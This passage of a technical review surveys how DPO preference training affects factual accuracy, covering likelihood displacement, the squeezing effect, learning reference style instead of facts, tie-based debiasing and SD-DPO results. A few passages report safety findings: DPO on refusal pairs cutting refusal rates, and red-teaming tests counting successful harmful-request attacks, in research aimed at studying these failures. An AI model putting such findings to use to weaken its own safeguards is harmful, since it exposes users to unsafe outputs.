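Here $h(y_{<k})$ is the hidden embedding after the question and the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer. The first term is large when the two answers have similar embeddings, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the embeddings are free parameters, so this prediction needed an empirical test.

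The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five points from the lowest score to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset. For all the models, the results followed the order of the scores exactly, with the chosen answers losing more probability as CHES rose. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answers gained probability. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor similarity between the final hidden embeddings predicted the effect, although earlier researchers had suggested that edit distance would. A word-overlap score is therefore unlikely to identify the pairs that cause this loss, and computing CHES requires running the model on both answers.

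When two texts differ only in the last token, such as the Apollo sentences ending in 1969 and 1968 when each year is one token, the two sums are identical and CHES is 0, the highest possible score for sums of the same length. The shared words also cancel in the loss, so training acts directly on the year. That may help explain why nearly identical summaries worked best for Ye and colleagues. However, the probability taken from 1968 can still go to a third year instead of 1969.

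CHES also tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the preferred one, because nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive and a longer answer adds more of them. Training a model to prefer short reference answers over its own longer ones should therefore be especially prone to displacement, though Razin and colleagues didn't test that setting.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests and was then trained with DPO on these pairs, with refusals labeled as preferable. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals. The training was meant only to raise the refusal rate, but lowered it from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals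 less than filtering did.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often works well for general instructions, so displacement must often be harmless.

### The squeezing effect

Training can also lower the reference answer's probability when the rejected answer is nothing like it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect, which comes from the softmax. A training step that lowers one token's log-probability raises the score of each other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them rises the most.

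The table shows one such step (of size 1) on four tokens, first against the least probable token and then against the most probable. It leaves out the part of DPO's update meant to raise the probability of the chosen answer.

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

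If B belongs to the reference answer, rejecting D makes the reference less probable, and rejecting A makes it more probable. Ren and Sutherland use this difference to explain why DPO tends to work better when the rejected answers come from the model itself. Answers from other sources are often ones the model would almost never give, like D.

Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on answers from existing datasets. Nearly every answer they tracked lost probability, including the chosen ones, and the probability went to the tokens that were already most likely. To measure this, they added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, given the chosen answer's earlier tokens. The total rose from -113 to -63 in eight passes over the data, whereas SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from -130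 to -90. They suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat the same phrases after preference training.

One remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable under the model. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model to one trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred it 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges preferred it only 47% of the time, presumably because it had just learned to write the worse answers as well.

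The model's own wrong answers to factual questions are usually probable already, so this extra step should be unnecessary at first. But as training makes a wrong answer less probable, the pair moves from the last column of the table towards the one before it, and continued training strengthens whichever answer is then the most probable. This is another reason to collect new answers between rounds.

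### Protecting the reference answer

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop the chosen answer from losing probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, analyse its loss, which in the notation used here is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m - \lambda \max(0, -a)\,]\big)$$

where $a$ is the change in the reference answer's log-probability since training began and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. If the reference answer gains probability, the loss is the same as in DPO. If it loses some, the penalty cancels part or all of the margin. In the earlier example where the reference fell by 2 and the model's answer by 7, a $\lambda$ of 5 raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974, which is worse than before training.

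Cho and colleagues object that a large drop in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh the penalty. If the reference answer falls by 2 and the rejected answer by 30, the loss is only 0.153. As with DPO, the loss can approach its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, however far the reference answer's probability falls, as long as it stays above zero.

Another common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT loss pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. Training then becomes mostly SFT, and a much smaller weight barely helps.

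Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected answer. In the margin, it replaces that answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities. An equal mixture can't fall below half the starting probability, so suppressing the answer adds at most 0.69 to the margin, and any further gain requires raising the reference answer's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, with this mixture, the reference answer keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step and the data contain only one pair. The proof does not cover data with many pairs.

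Later work proposes other remedies:

- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and squeezing as the same effect. It keeps the loss and changes the optimizer, using one that avoids parameter settings where the loss curves steeply.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reduces the downward push on the rejected answer.
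- *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to reinforcement learning and identifies individual tokens that would do harm before the model updates on them.
- *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the starting model's greedy answer. It calls this DPOP, which is also the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive.

The last remedy would add little to the first round of a method like PASTA, where the greedy answer is already the rejected one.

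### Near misses compared with gross errors

In two experiments that compared equal numbers of pairs, larger gaps between the two answers gave better results. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the lower the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports a similar but weaker pattern, also with 5,000 pairs per group. On the main score of SysBench, a test of following instructions, training on pairs with a gap of at least 3 gave 83.2, compared with 82.9 for a gap of 2 and 80.9 for a gap of 1.

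Yao and colleagues found similar results. Training on the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points on average, while training on pairs drawn from the half with the largest gaps raised it by 3 to 4 points.

The usual explanation is that when two ratings are close, the judge may well have ranked the answers in the wrong order, and a large gap makes that less likely. Such errors are less of a concern when the chosen answer is a correct reference. If the reference dates the moon landing to 1969, an answer of 1968 is wrong despite being only a year off, so the pair is correctly labeled. These experiments are therefore weak evidence against using factual near misses.

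The evidence for hard negatives is also indirect. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* argues that the hardest wrong answers may matter most, but bases this on research into search systems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an easy negative. Ye and colleagues' result with nearly identical summaries also favours near misses.

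These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "near" means something different in each. For Pang and colleagues it refers to a gap in quality, for Ren and Sutherland to the probability of the rejected answer, for Ye and colleagues to shared wording, and for Razin and colleagues to shared internal representation. An answer can be near in one sense and far in another. For example, the date 1968 is almost right, but the model may never give it. The denial of the Moon landing is grossly wrong, but if the model often gives it, rejecting it should cause little squeezing. None of these comparisons varied only the size of the factual error while keeping a reference answer as the chosen one, so they don't establish how wrong a rejected answer should be to maximize factual accuracy.

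Pang and colleagues suggest using different losses for different pairs. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, then with SFT on only the chosen answers from the 7,387 closer pairs. They report better results than with DPO on three benchmarks that use a language model as judge. Applied to factual questions, this would avoid displacement on near misses, but the model would no longer be trained directly against the wrong date in those pairs.

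## Learning style instead of facts

The degree of wrongness helps only if the model learns from what is wrong with the rejected answers. When the reference answer is always the chosen one, a model can also lower the loss by learning what reference answers sound like. The argument has three steps:

1. The reference answers come from one source and the model's own from another, so the two sets differ in style.
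2. The DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows, whichever feature of the text causes the growth.
3. A model can therefore lower the loss on every pair by making the reference style more probable, even on questions where it still has the fact wrong.

An easy way to check whether the two styles differ is to train a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *More is Less* for pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. On a scale from 0 for rejected to 1 for chosen, GPT-4o's answers scored close to 1 and the model's own close to 0, with almost no overlap. The classifier was linear, so it probably wasn't separating the answers by factual accuracy. When the model wrote both answers and a reward model picked the better one, the scores overlapped much more.

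The argument shows only that a model can learn style this way. Most pairs differ in facts as well as style, so the model might learn both, but the argument doesn't show how much of each.

### A theory of surface features

Moya and colleagues answer this question for a simplified model. They describe every answer by a list of numbers $\phi$, its features. Some features determine how good the answer is, and others are surface features that merely correlate with quality in the training data. The model is log-linear, which means that it gives each feature a weight and

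$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

A pair then affects the loss only through $\Delta\phi$, the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The margin is $\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since training began. As long as $\beta$ times the margin stays close to zero, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta$$

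Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. Only the part with $\mu$ acts at the first step, which is why training picks up surface features so early. The part with $\Sigma$ grows with the weights until the two balance, at

$$\tilde\theta^* = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Fitting every pair's margin to $2/\beta$ by least squares would give these same weights. The target is the same whether the two answers differ factually a lot, a little or not at all.

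Moya and colleagues identify two ways that training can give weight to a surface feature. One, which they call mean spurious bias, occurs when the feature is stronger on average in the chosen answers. Training on reference answers is an extreme case, because the chosen answer in every pair comes from the reference source and shares its habits.

The other is correlation leakage, which can occur even if the surface feature averages to zero. Suppose half the pairs differ by 3 in quality and 1 in style, and half by 1 in quality and -1 in style. Then $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ is (0.5, -0.5). The style weight is negative because it lowers the margin of the pairs with a large quality difference and raises the margin of the others, making the two equal.

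More data of the same kind doesn't help. $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over the source of the pairs, so extra pairs only give a more precise estimate of the same solution. Moya and colleagues split the model's error in use into an estimation part, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift part, which does not. The shift part does harm only if style and quality are related differently in use than in training. If brief, confident answers were nearly always true in the training pairs, a preference for them does little harm until the model starts giving such answers to questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

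The theory covers only changes to feature weights, but a real language model can also change the features themselves during training. The approximation also requires small margins, which usually means early in training. In tests on log-linear models, the learned style weights matched the formula while margins were small, but matching them later required second-order terms. When training on reference answers, the exact loss has no minimum, so training would not end at the formula's balance point.

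### An example with two features

Take one feature for fact, which is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and one for style, which is 1 for the reference style and 0 for the model's own. All reference answers are true. Half of the model's own answers are false, so those pairs differ by (1, 1). The other half are true and differ from the reference only in style, by (0, 1). If the reference is always the chosen answer, then

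$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\-2 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Training puts all the weight on style. A style weight of 1 already gives every pair the same margin, so adding weight on fact could only make the fit worse.

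If the answers stay the same but a coin toss decides which one is chosen in each pair with two true answers, those pairs differ by (0, 1) half the time and by (0, -1) the other half. $\Sigma$ stays the same, because changing the sign of a difference doesn't change the products of its components. But $\mu$ becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the solution is (1, 0), with all the weight on fact.

A researcher could also leave out the pairs with two true answers, as a perfect judge would. Every remaining pair then differs by (1, 1), so nothing in the data distinguishes fact from style. The matrix $\Sigma$ then has no inverse, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. Training that starts from zero raises both weights by the same amount at each step and ends at (0.5, 0.5).

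| Pairs in which the model's own answer is true | Fact weight | Style weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reference always chosen | 0 | 1 |
| Reference chosen in three out of four | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left out of the training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chosen answer picked at random | 1 | 0 |

The weights are in units of $2/\beta$, so $\beta$ times the margin equals 2 on the pairs with a false answer. The approximation holds only when this value is far below 1, so the table is an illustration rather than a prediction. Following the exact loss in small steps gives a less extreme result. When the reference is always chosen, both weights keep growing, but the fact weight never exceeds half the style weight. With random labels, the style weight rises at first and then returns towards zero, while the fact weight keeps growing.

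The example favours facts too much because it treats truth as a single feature shared by all questions. Learning that Apollo 11 landed in 1969 doesn't help with a question about Fujii Kaze, but learning the reference style lowers the loss on both. Suppose there are $N$ questions, each with its own fact feature and all with the same style feature, and all of the model's own answers are false. Each training step then raises the style weight $N$ times as much as any one fact weight. With 1,000 questions, style accounts for 99.9% of every margin. A model may have some general feature that separates what it knows from what it is guessing, which would narrow the gap between style and facts. Without such a feature, style is also the only thing learned in training that carries over to new questions.

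### Training on ties

A tie is a pair whose two answers are equally good and differ only in surface features. Moya and colleagues add ties to ordinary preference data and choose the winner of each at random, without changing the DPO loss. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m) + \log\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

which is lowest at a margin of 0. Ties therefore penalize a preference for either style and leave the fact weights alone. In the simplified model, if ties make up a quarter of the data and vary in style as much as the ordinary pairs, the style weights shrink to at most 75% of their former size. If the variance in style is five times as large among the ties, the limit is 37.5%.

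The researchers then tested a small neural network that received both kinds of feature in scrambled form. When they reversed the correlation between surface features and quality, the network preferred the better option only about 25% of the time. Adding more training data of the original kind did not change this, but making ties a quarter of the data raised the figure to about 70%.

In their language-model experiment, the model had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined quality. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees correlated with quality in the training data but did not determine it. The table gives the share of correct choices.

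| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with added ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Before ties were added, the model still did better than chance when the correlation was reversed, so it had learned the real criteria as well as the surface ones. Both models scored 92% on the ordinary test set, so the problem could not be seen there.

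The prompt contained everything the model needed to choose a hotel, so the experiment is good evidence about what a model takes into account when comparing options, but little evidence about facts it has to recall. The ties were also chosen to differ greatly in attributes already known to be irrelevant, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the model already favours neither answer, and its effect grows with the margin between them. In the method that needs less compute, the researchers first train a model on the ordinary pairs and calculate its margin on every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction, then train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and these ties.

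They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a similar hotel task and on one with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always the right choice. They inserted an emoji into both responses, usually more times in the safe one during training and fewer times in the test. With 500 random ties, accuracy when the correlation was reversed was 74.6% for hotels and 59.3% for emojis. With the 500 largest-margin ties, it was 92.1% and 68.4%. A method that needs more computation, because it estimates how each tie would change the model, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

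The emoji task is closer to what people usually mean by style, because the surface feature is in the text of the response. Its result was weaker, even though the researchers knew exactly which feature to remove. They note that natural preference data would require a way to change an answer's style without changing its quality.

For factual questions, such ties may already be available, because a true answer from the model nearly ties with the reference answer, and a judge that sorts the model's answers into true and false finds these pairs anyway. PASTA uses these pairs but always marks the reference as preferred, which is the worst option in the two-feature example. *Style-Debiased DPO*, the later method by Yamamoto and Kawahara, addresses the same bias. Judge errors would do less damage in a tie than in a mislabeled pair. If the judge accepted a false answer as true, the tie would train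 the model to be indifferent between that answer and the reference, rather than to prefer the false answer.

### Pairs that mix sources

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pairs in which the chosen answer comes from an outside source and the rejected answer comes from the model itself, although they mainly measured safety, not accuracy. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using SFT and then DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only where the two answers came from. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests designed to test its safeguards and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harm score. The table averages the results over the six models.

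| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | 56.5% |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's other answer | 25.7% |
| Best of eleven models' answers | Worst of the same answers | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% |

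Training with GPT-4o's answers brought the loss close to zero within a few steps, but these models were among the least safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial differences between the two sources of answers.

That is plausible, but the settings also differed in how the preferred answer was chosen. In the two safest settings, a reward model ranked the answers. In the three least safe ones, the outside answer was chosen automatically, even if the model's own was safer, so some of the failures may come from wrong labels. The pairs from eleven models give this some support, because they mix sources and still did fairly well. But no single source always supplied the chosen answer in those pairs, so style was also a poorer guide to the label. The results therefore can't separate the effect of style from that of wrong labels.

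Wang and colleagues also tried removing the surface differences one at a time. They first trained one model to favor the dataset's preferred answers over its own, and attacks on it succeeded 51% of the time. When they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, the rate was 49%. Deleting stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols, raised it to 60%. Keeping only pairs whose answers GPT-4 had rated equally relevant gave 53%. If style is the cause, it includes differences that these changes did not remove.

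The effect on knowledge was much smaller. In separate runs on 10,000 general prompts, training on pairs that included GPT-4o's answers led to an average score of 52% on TruthfulQA, compared with 46% for pairs made only from the model's own answers. On MMLU's exam questions, the scores were 54% and 55% respectively. SPIN also reduced common misconceptions without improving exam knowledge. A model can therefore improve on TruthfulQA even when the answers in each pair are easy to tell apart by style, though part of the improvement could come from imitating GPT-4o's more careful manner.

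In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added surface cues to training data. In the factual task, models answered a question about a passage. The correct answers shared a feature, such as a particular word or a date, in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and used GPT-4o mini to grade their answers on wider test data. The table gives average accuracy at each percentage.

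| Cue shared by the correct answers | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| A particular word | 46.6% to 46.9% | 30.5% to 30.7% |
| A date | 39.9% to 42.3% | 31.1% to 30.2% |
| Located in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% to 32.0% | 30.5% to 30.1% |
| Always "no answer" | 46.5% to 10.8% | 30.9% to 28.4% |

SFT did better in most settings. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that preference training puts too much emphasis on any token that correlates with correctness. Their results offer little support for this, since DPO's accuracy hardly changed when the cue became nine times as common. The DPO runs may have changed the models very little, because they made one pass over the data, while SFT made three at almost seven times the learning rate. The paper doesn't report the untrained models' accuracy or include a condition without cues, so it can't show which explanation is right.

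The cues were also sometimes relevant. In the published example of the date cue, the question is when the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez made his world championship debut. The chosen answer gives 13 April 2008, and the rejected one contains no date. Learning to prefer answers with dates is useful for such questions.

On arithmetic problems, DPO scored well above SFT, and the cues affected neither method. When the correct solutions contained a particular word, DPO's accuracy went from 77.5% to 78.1% and SFT's from 55.1% to 56.7%. The study therefore gives no clear sign that DPO learned the inserted style, which is weak evidence against the strongest version of the argument. However, its preference pairs did not systematically compare reference answers with the trained model's own answers.

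### Pairs that keep the wording fixed

Researchers can build pairs of answers that differ in little besides the fact, instead of adding ties. Ye and colleagues got their best results with nearly identical summaries, which suggests that this works. The methods below build such pairs from the model's own answer and a reference or corrected answer.

In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) use direct preference optimization (DPO) to change individual facts in a model. Their method, knowledge DPO, builds the rejected answer one token at a time. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the question and the reference answer up to that point. These predictions make up the rejected answer, but they are not fed back to the model when it predicts later tokens.

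In their example, the aim is to make a model believe that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy". If the model answers freely, it writes "Rosario, Argentina", and ordinary DPO lowers the probability of both words. In knowledge DPO, the model still predicts "Rosario" at the first position. At the second, it sees "Milan" and predicts "Italy", which matches the reference. The loss compares

$$\sum_k \log p_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k \log p_\theta(y^-_k \mid x, y^+_{<k})$$

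so the two terms for "Italy" cancel, and training acts only on "Milan" and "Rosario". It also leaves alone the true association between Rosario and Argentina, which ordinary DPO might weaken.

This removes any difference in length, because both answers have the same number of tokens. It also removes every token on which the model already agrees with the reference. Some differences in style remain. If the reference begins with "Apollo 11" and the model would have begun with "The", the two answers differ only in style at that position. The method can also penalize a correct continuation. After "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in", a model might predict "July", which is correct but counts as rejected because the reference continues with "1969".

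After 100 edits in a row, knowledge DPO had no clear advantage over ordinary DPO. After 500, it made more of the intended changes and disturbed unrelated facts less. Llama-2-7B's average score on three general benchmarks fell from 62.76 to 61.86 with knowledge DPO and to 58.68 with ordinary DPO. Much of the drop came from MMLU, where the score fell from 41.24 to 38.83 with knowledge DPO and to 35.68 with ordinary DPO. Holding the prefix fixed seems to limit side effects that accumulate over many edits. The reference answers in these datasets are only a few words long, so there was little style to learn.

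Success in that study means agreement with the target, whether or not the target is true. One of the datasets consists of deliberately counterfactual statements. In another, the target answer to a question about the ecological status of the Bali myna, a bird, is "myna", and the evaluation counts that answer as correct.

A different approach is to correct the model's own answer. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) have a model write one sentence at a time. The model picks out details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It answers these from its own knowledge or from search results, then revises details that the evidence contradicts and rewrites sentences that the evidence doesn't cover. The corrected text becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one.

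The chosen answer starts as the model's own, so it keeps much of the model's vocabulary and format. But a rewritten sentence may be shorter or more cautious, and the method marks claims it still can't verify as "not sure". If those markers stay in the chosen answers, they are a perfect surface cue for telling chosen answers from rejected ones.

Kang and colleagues report that preference training on these pairs makes a model more factual. In biographies by Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fact-checking program accepted 36.8% of individual claims without correction, 46.7% when the model checked itself, and 76.9% when it used search results. The chosen answers are therefore more accurate on average, particularly with search. But these percentages describe answers corrected while the model writes them, so they don't measure what a model retains after training.

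AVES-DPO (2026) trains image-and-text models on corrected versions of their own answers, and HII-DPO (2026) uses pairs of answers that share a prefix. The shared prefix cancels in the margin, so the model can't learn its style, but the two answers can still differ in style after the prefix.

Matching the wording of the two answers also has a drawback, because it can make their internal representations similar in the way that Razin and colleagues linked to likelihood displacement.

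### Tests that separate style from fact

A rise in accuracy after training may mean that the model learned facts, or only that it learned a style that earns better grades. Researchers can test which happened by writing four answers to each question, a true and a false one in the reference's style and a true and a false one in the model's own style. The false answer in the reference's style is the reference answer with the key detail replaced. The table shows hypothetical changes in each answer's log-probability during training.

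| | Reference style | Own style |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | +4 | +1 |
| False answer | +3 | 0 |

In an ordinary pair, the true answer is in the reference style and the false answer is in the model's own style. The true answer has gained 4 on the false one, which looks like a success, but it has gained only 1 when both answers are in the same style. The other 3 come from the change in style. A false answer in the reference style has therefore gained 2 on a true answer in the model's own style. This last comparison is the counterpart of reversing the correlation in the hotel experiment.

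If false answers in the reference style are hard to write, pairs of true answers, which are tied on accuracy, can partly replace them. *Selective Tie Learning* measures reliance on surface features by the average squared margin on ties held out from training. This average would be zero for a model that had learned no preference between the styles. Because it measures only reliance on style, researchers still need to sample answers to find out whether the model knows more.

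An evaluation can also hold length and phrasing constant. If a question asks only for a year, both the old and the new model have to answer in a token or two, so neither can gain by stopping earlier. A gain that disappears under this restriction probably came from style. Matching the average length of the training answers is a weaker test, since Wang and colleagues found that the problem persisted after this matching.

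A model that has only memorized a string of words will tend to fail on paraphrased questions, but a good result on paraphrases alone doesn't rule out that the model has learned a style, since it would apply that style to any wording. Rozner and colleagues include paraphrased questions in their success rate, and they also ask about consequences of the edited fact. With Llama-3-8B, knowledge DPO succeeded on 90.2% of the edited facts and their paraphrases after 100 edits, but on only 40.9% of the questions that required reasoning from them.

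The strictest control is to train a second model on false answers written in the reference style. Researchers would replace the key detail in each chosen answer with a false one, leave the rejected answers unchanged, and test both models on questions that neither training set covers. If the second model improves as much as the one trained on the original reference answers, the facts in those answers can't have caused the improvement.

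## When the rejected answer is correct

If the reference answer is always the chosen one, a model that already knows most of the facts will produce mostly pairs in which the rejected answer is true, like the one about the Chrysler Building. Yamamoto and Kawahara studied this problem in *Style-Debiased DPO* (September 2026).

Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 4,609 questions from memory. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long stories and articles, on which guessing would score 25%. The model scored 41.24% at first and 56.21% after continued pretraining on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the 265 articles. GPT-5-mini then wrote 26,291 new questions with reference answers. Each question became two preference pairs, one with answer options and one without. A judge found about two thirds of the model's own answers correct.

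Ordinary DPO on these pairs, at the original DPO paper's learning rate, made the model worse. The best checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) scored 52.77%, and the final model scored 47.01%.

Models can recover from having correct answers rejected. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on decimal sums, with a checker that rejected correct answers containing the code for a displayed formula. The models first stopped using that format, then learned the arithmetic and ended with about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. But those models kept writing new answers during training and were rewarded for any correct one in another format. A fixed set of DPO pairs doesn't allow this, because the model's own answer is always the rejected one.

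### Two scores for factual agreement

Style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO) first sorts the model's own answers into correct and wrong, using a cut-off of 0.5 on scores from a GPT-5-mini judge. Yamamoto and Kawahara use two versions of this score.

For the pairwise score, the judge sees the question, the reference answer and the model's own answer. Its instructions are to ignore format, length and level of detail, and to compare only the facts. For the document-grounded score, the judge also sees the source article and considers whether the answer captures its key terms, the characters' motives and the causes of events. A program then multiplies the judge's score by

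$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{v_{\text{own}}}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the share of an answer's words that lie in runs of three or more words copied exactly from the article. The purpose is to lower the score of generic answers that make little use of the source.

This factor makes the score depend on wording again, although the score is supposed to measure facts. Suppose 40% of the words in the reference answer and 20% of the words in the model's own answer lie in such runs. The factor is then 0.5, which reduces a judge's score of 0.9 to 0.45. The answer counts as wrong even though the judge rated it nearly equivalent to the reference.

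On the multiple-choice pairs, about 11% of the model's answers count as wrong by the pairwise score and about 33% by the document-grounded one. Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the judge needs the article to detect errors of nuance, causality and character. That is plausible for questions about stories, but some of the additional "wrong" answers may be true answers in less bookish language. Moving the cut-off to 0.4 or 0.6 matters less, reclassifying at most 0.4% of pairs under the pairwise score and 7% under the document-grounded one.

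### Inverting the pairs

When the model's own answer is wrong, SD-DPO trains on the pair as usual. When it is correct, SD-DPO inverts the pair, so that the model's own answer becomes the chosen one and the reference answer the rejected one. If $p$ is the share of pairs whose own answer is wrong, the basic loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{own wrong}} \log\sigma(\beta m) \;-\; \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{\text{own correct}} \log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

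where $m$ is still the margin of the reference answer over the model's own.

Weighting the inverted pairs by $p/(1-p)$ cancels the effects of style. If 1,000 of 3,000 pairs have a wrong own answer, $p$ is 1/3 and the weight is 0.5. At the start of training every margin is 0, so all pairs push equally hard before weighting. The 1,000 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 1,000, and the 2,000 inverted pairs push it away with a strength of 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000. Only the ordinary pairs differ in their facts, so the inverted pairs don't cancel the factual part of their push.

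This works only if the style difference is the same in every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara give some evidence that it is similar on average. In the multiple-choice pairs, the model's wrong answers averaged 146 words and its correct ones 134, compared with 61 for the reference answers. Individual pairs vary much more.

Inversion also has the obvious drawback that the loss still pushes against a true text, since the reference answer in an inverted pair is true too. The justification is that this push cancels another one, not that the reference is worse.

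The version that Yamamoto and Kawahara trained has several additions:

- It weights each pair by how clear the judge's score is. With a score of $f$, a wrong answer gets a weight proportional to $1-f$ and a correct one a weight proportional to $f$. Wrong answers are therefore graded negatives, and one that scores 0.1 counts 1.5 times as much as one that scores 0.4.
- A penalty applies whenever a correct own answer becomes less probable than it was in the starting model. Like DPO-Positive, this guards against likelihood displacement.
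- Half of the training data are general preference pairs, on which the model trains with ordinary DPO to preserve its other abilities.
- The loss leaves out the token that ends an answer. Every reference answer closes with the same short formula and then stops, so inverting the pairs also trained the model not to stop. In early runs it repeated one sentence up to the length limit.

F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, also swaps labels, but only when the chosen answer is false and the rejected answer is true. If the reference answers were all correct, it would never swap a pair, and the model would still learn the reference style from pairs in which both answers are true.

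### Results on QuALITY

The table gives accuracy for one random seed. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest score on the test questions, which inflates the accuracy of every method.

| Preference training | Learning rate | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.21% | – |
| Ordinary DPO | Original | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| Ordinary DPO | Half | 56.01% | 54.64% |
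| Ordinary DPO | Quarter | 56.53% | 56.27% |
| Filtered by pairwise score | Original | 56.45% | 55.99% |
| Filtered by grounded score | Original | 55.29% | 48.84% |
| SamPO | Half | 57.32% | 57.32% |
| SD-DPO, grounded score | Half | 59.17% | 57.98% |

"Filtered" means the researchers removed the pairs in which the model's own answer was correct and trained on the rest with ordinary DPO. They also tried IPO and KTO, two alternatives to the DPO loss, but neither improved on the model from before preference training.

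SD-DPO's gain depends heavily on when training stops. Its best result came halfway through the data, where two other seeds scored 59.91% and 56.57%, for an average of 58.55% across the three runs. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the starting accuracy, and one run had dropped below it, to 55.79%.

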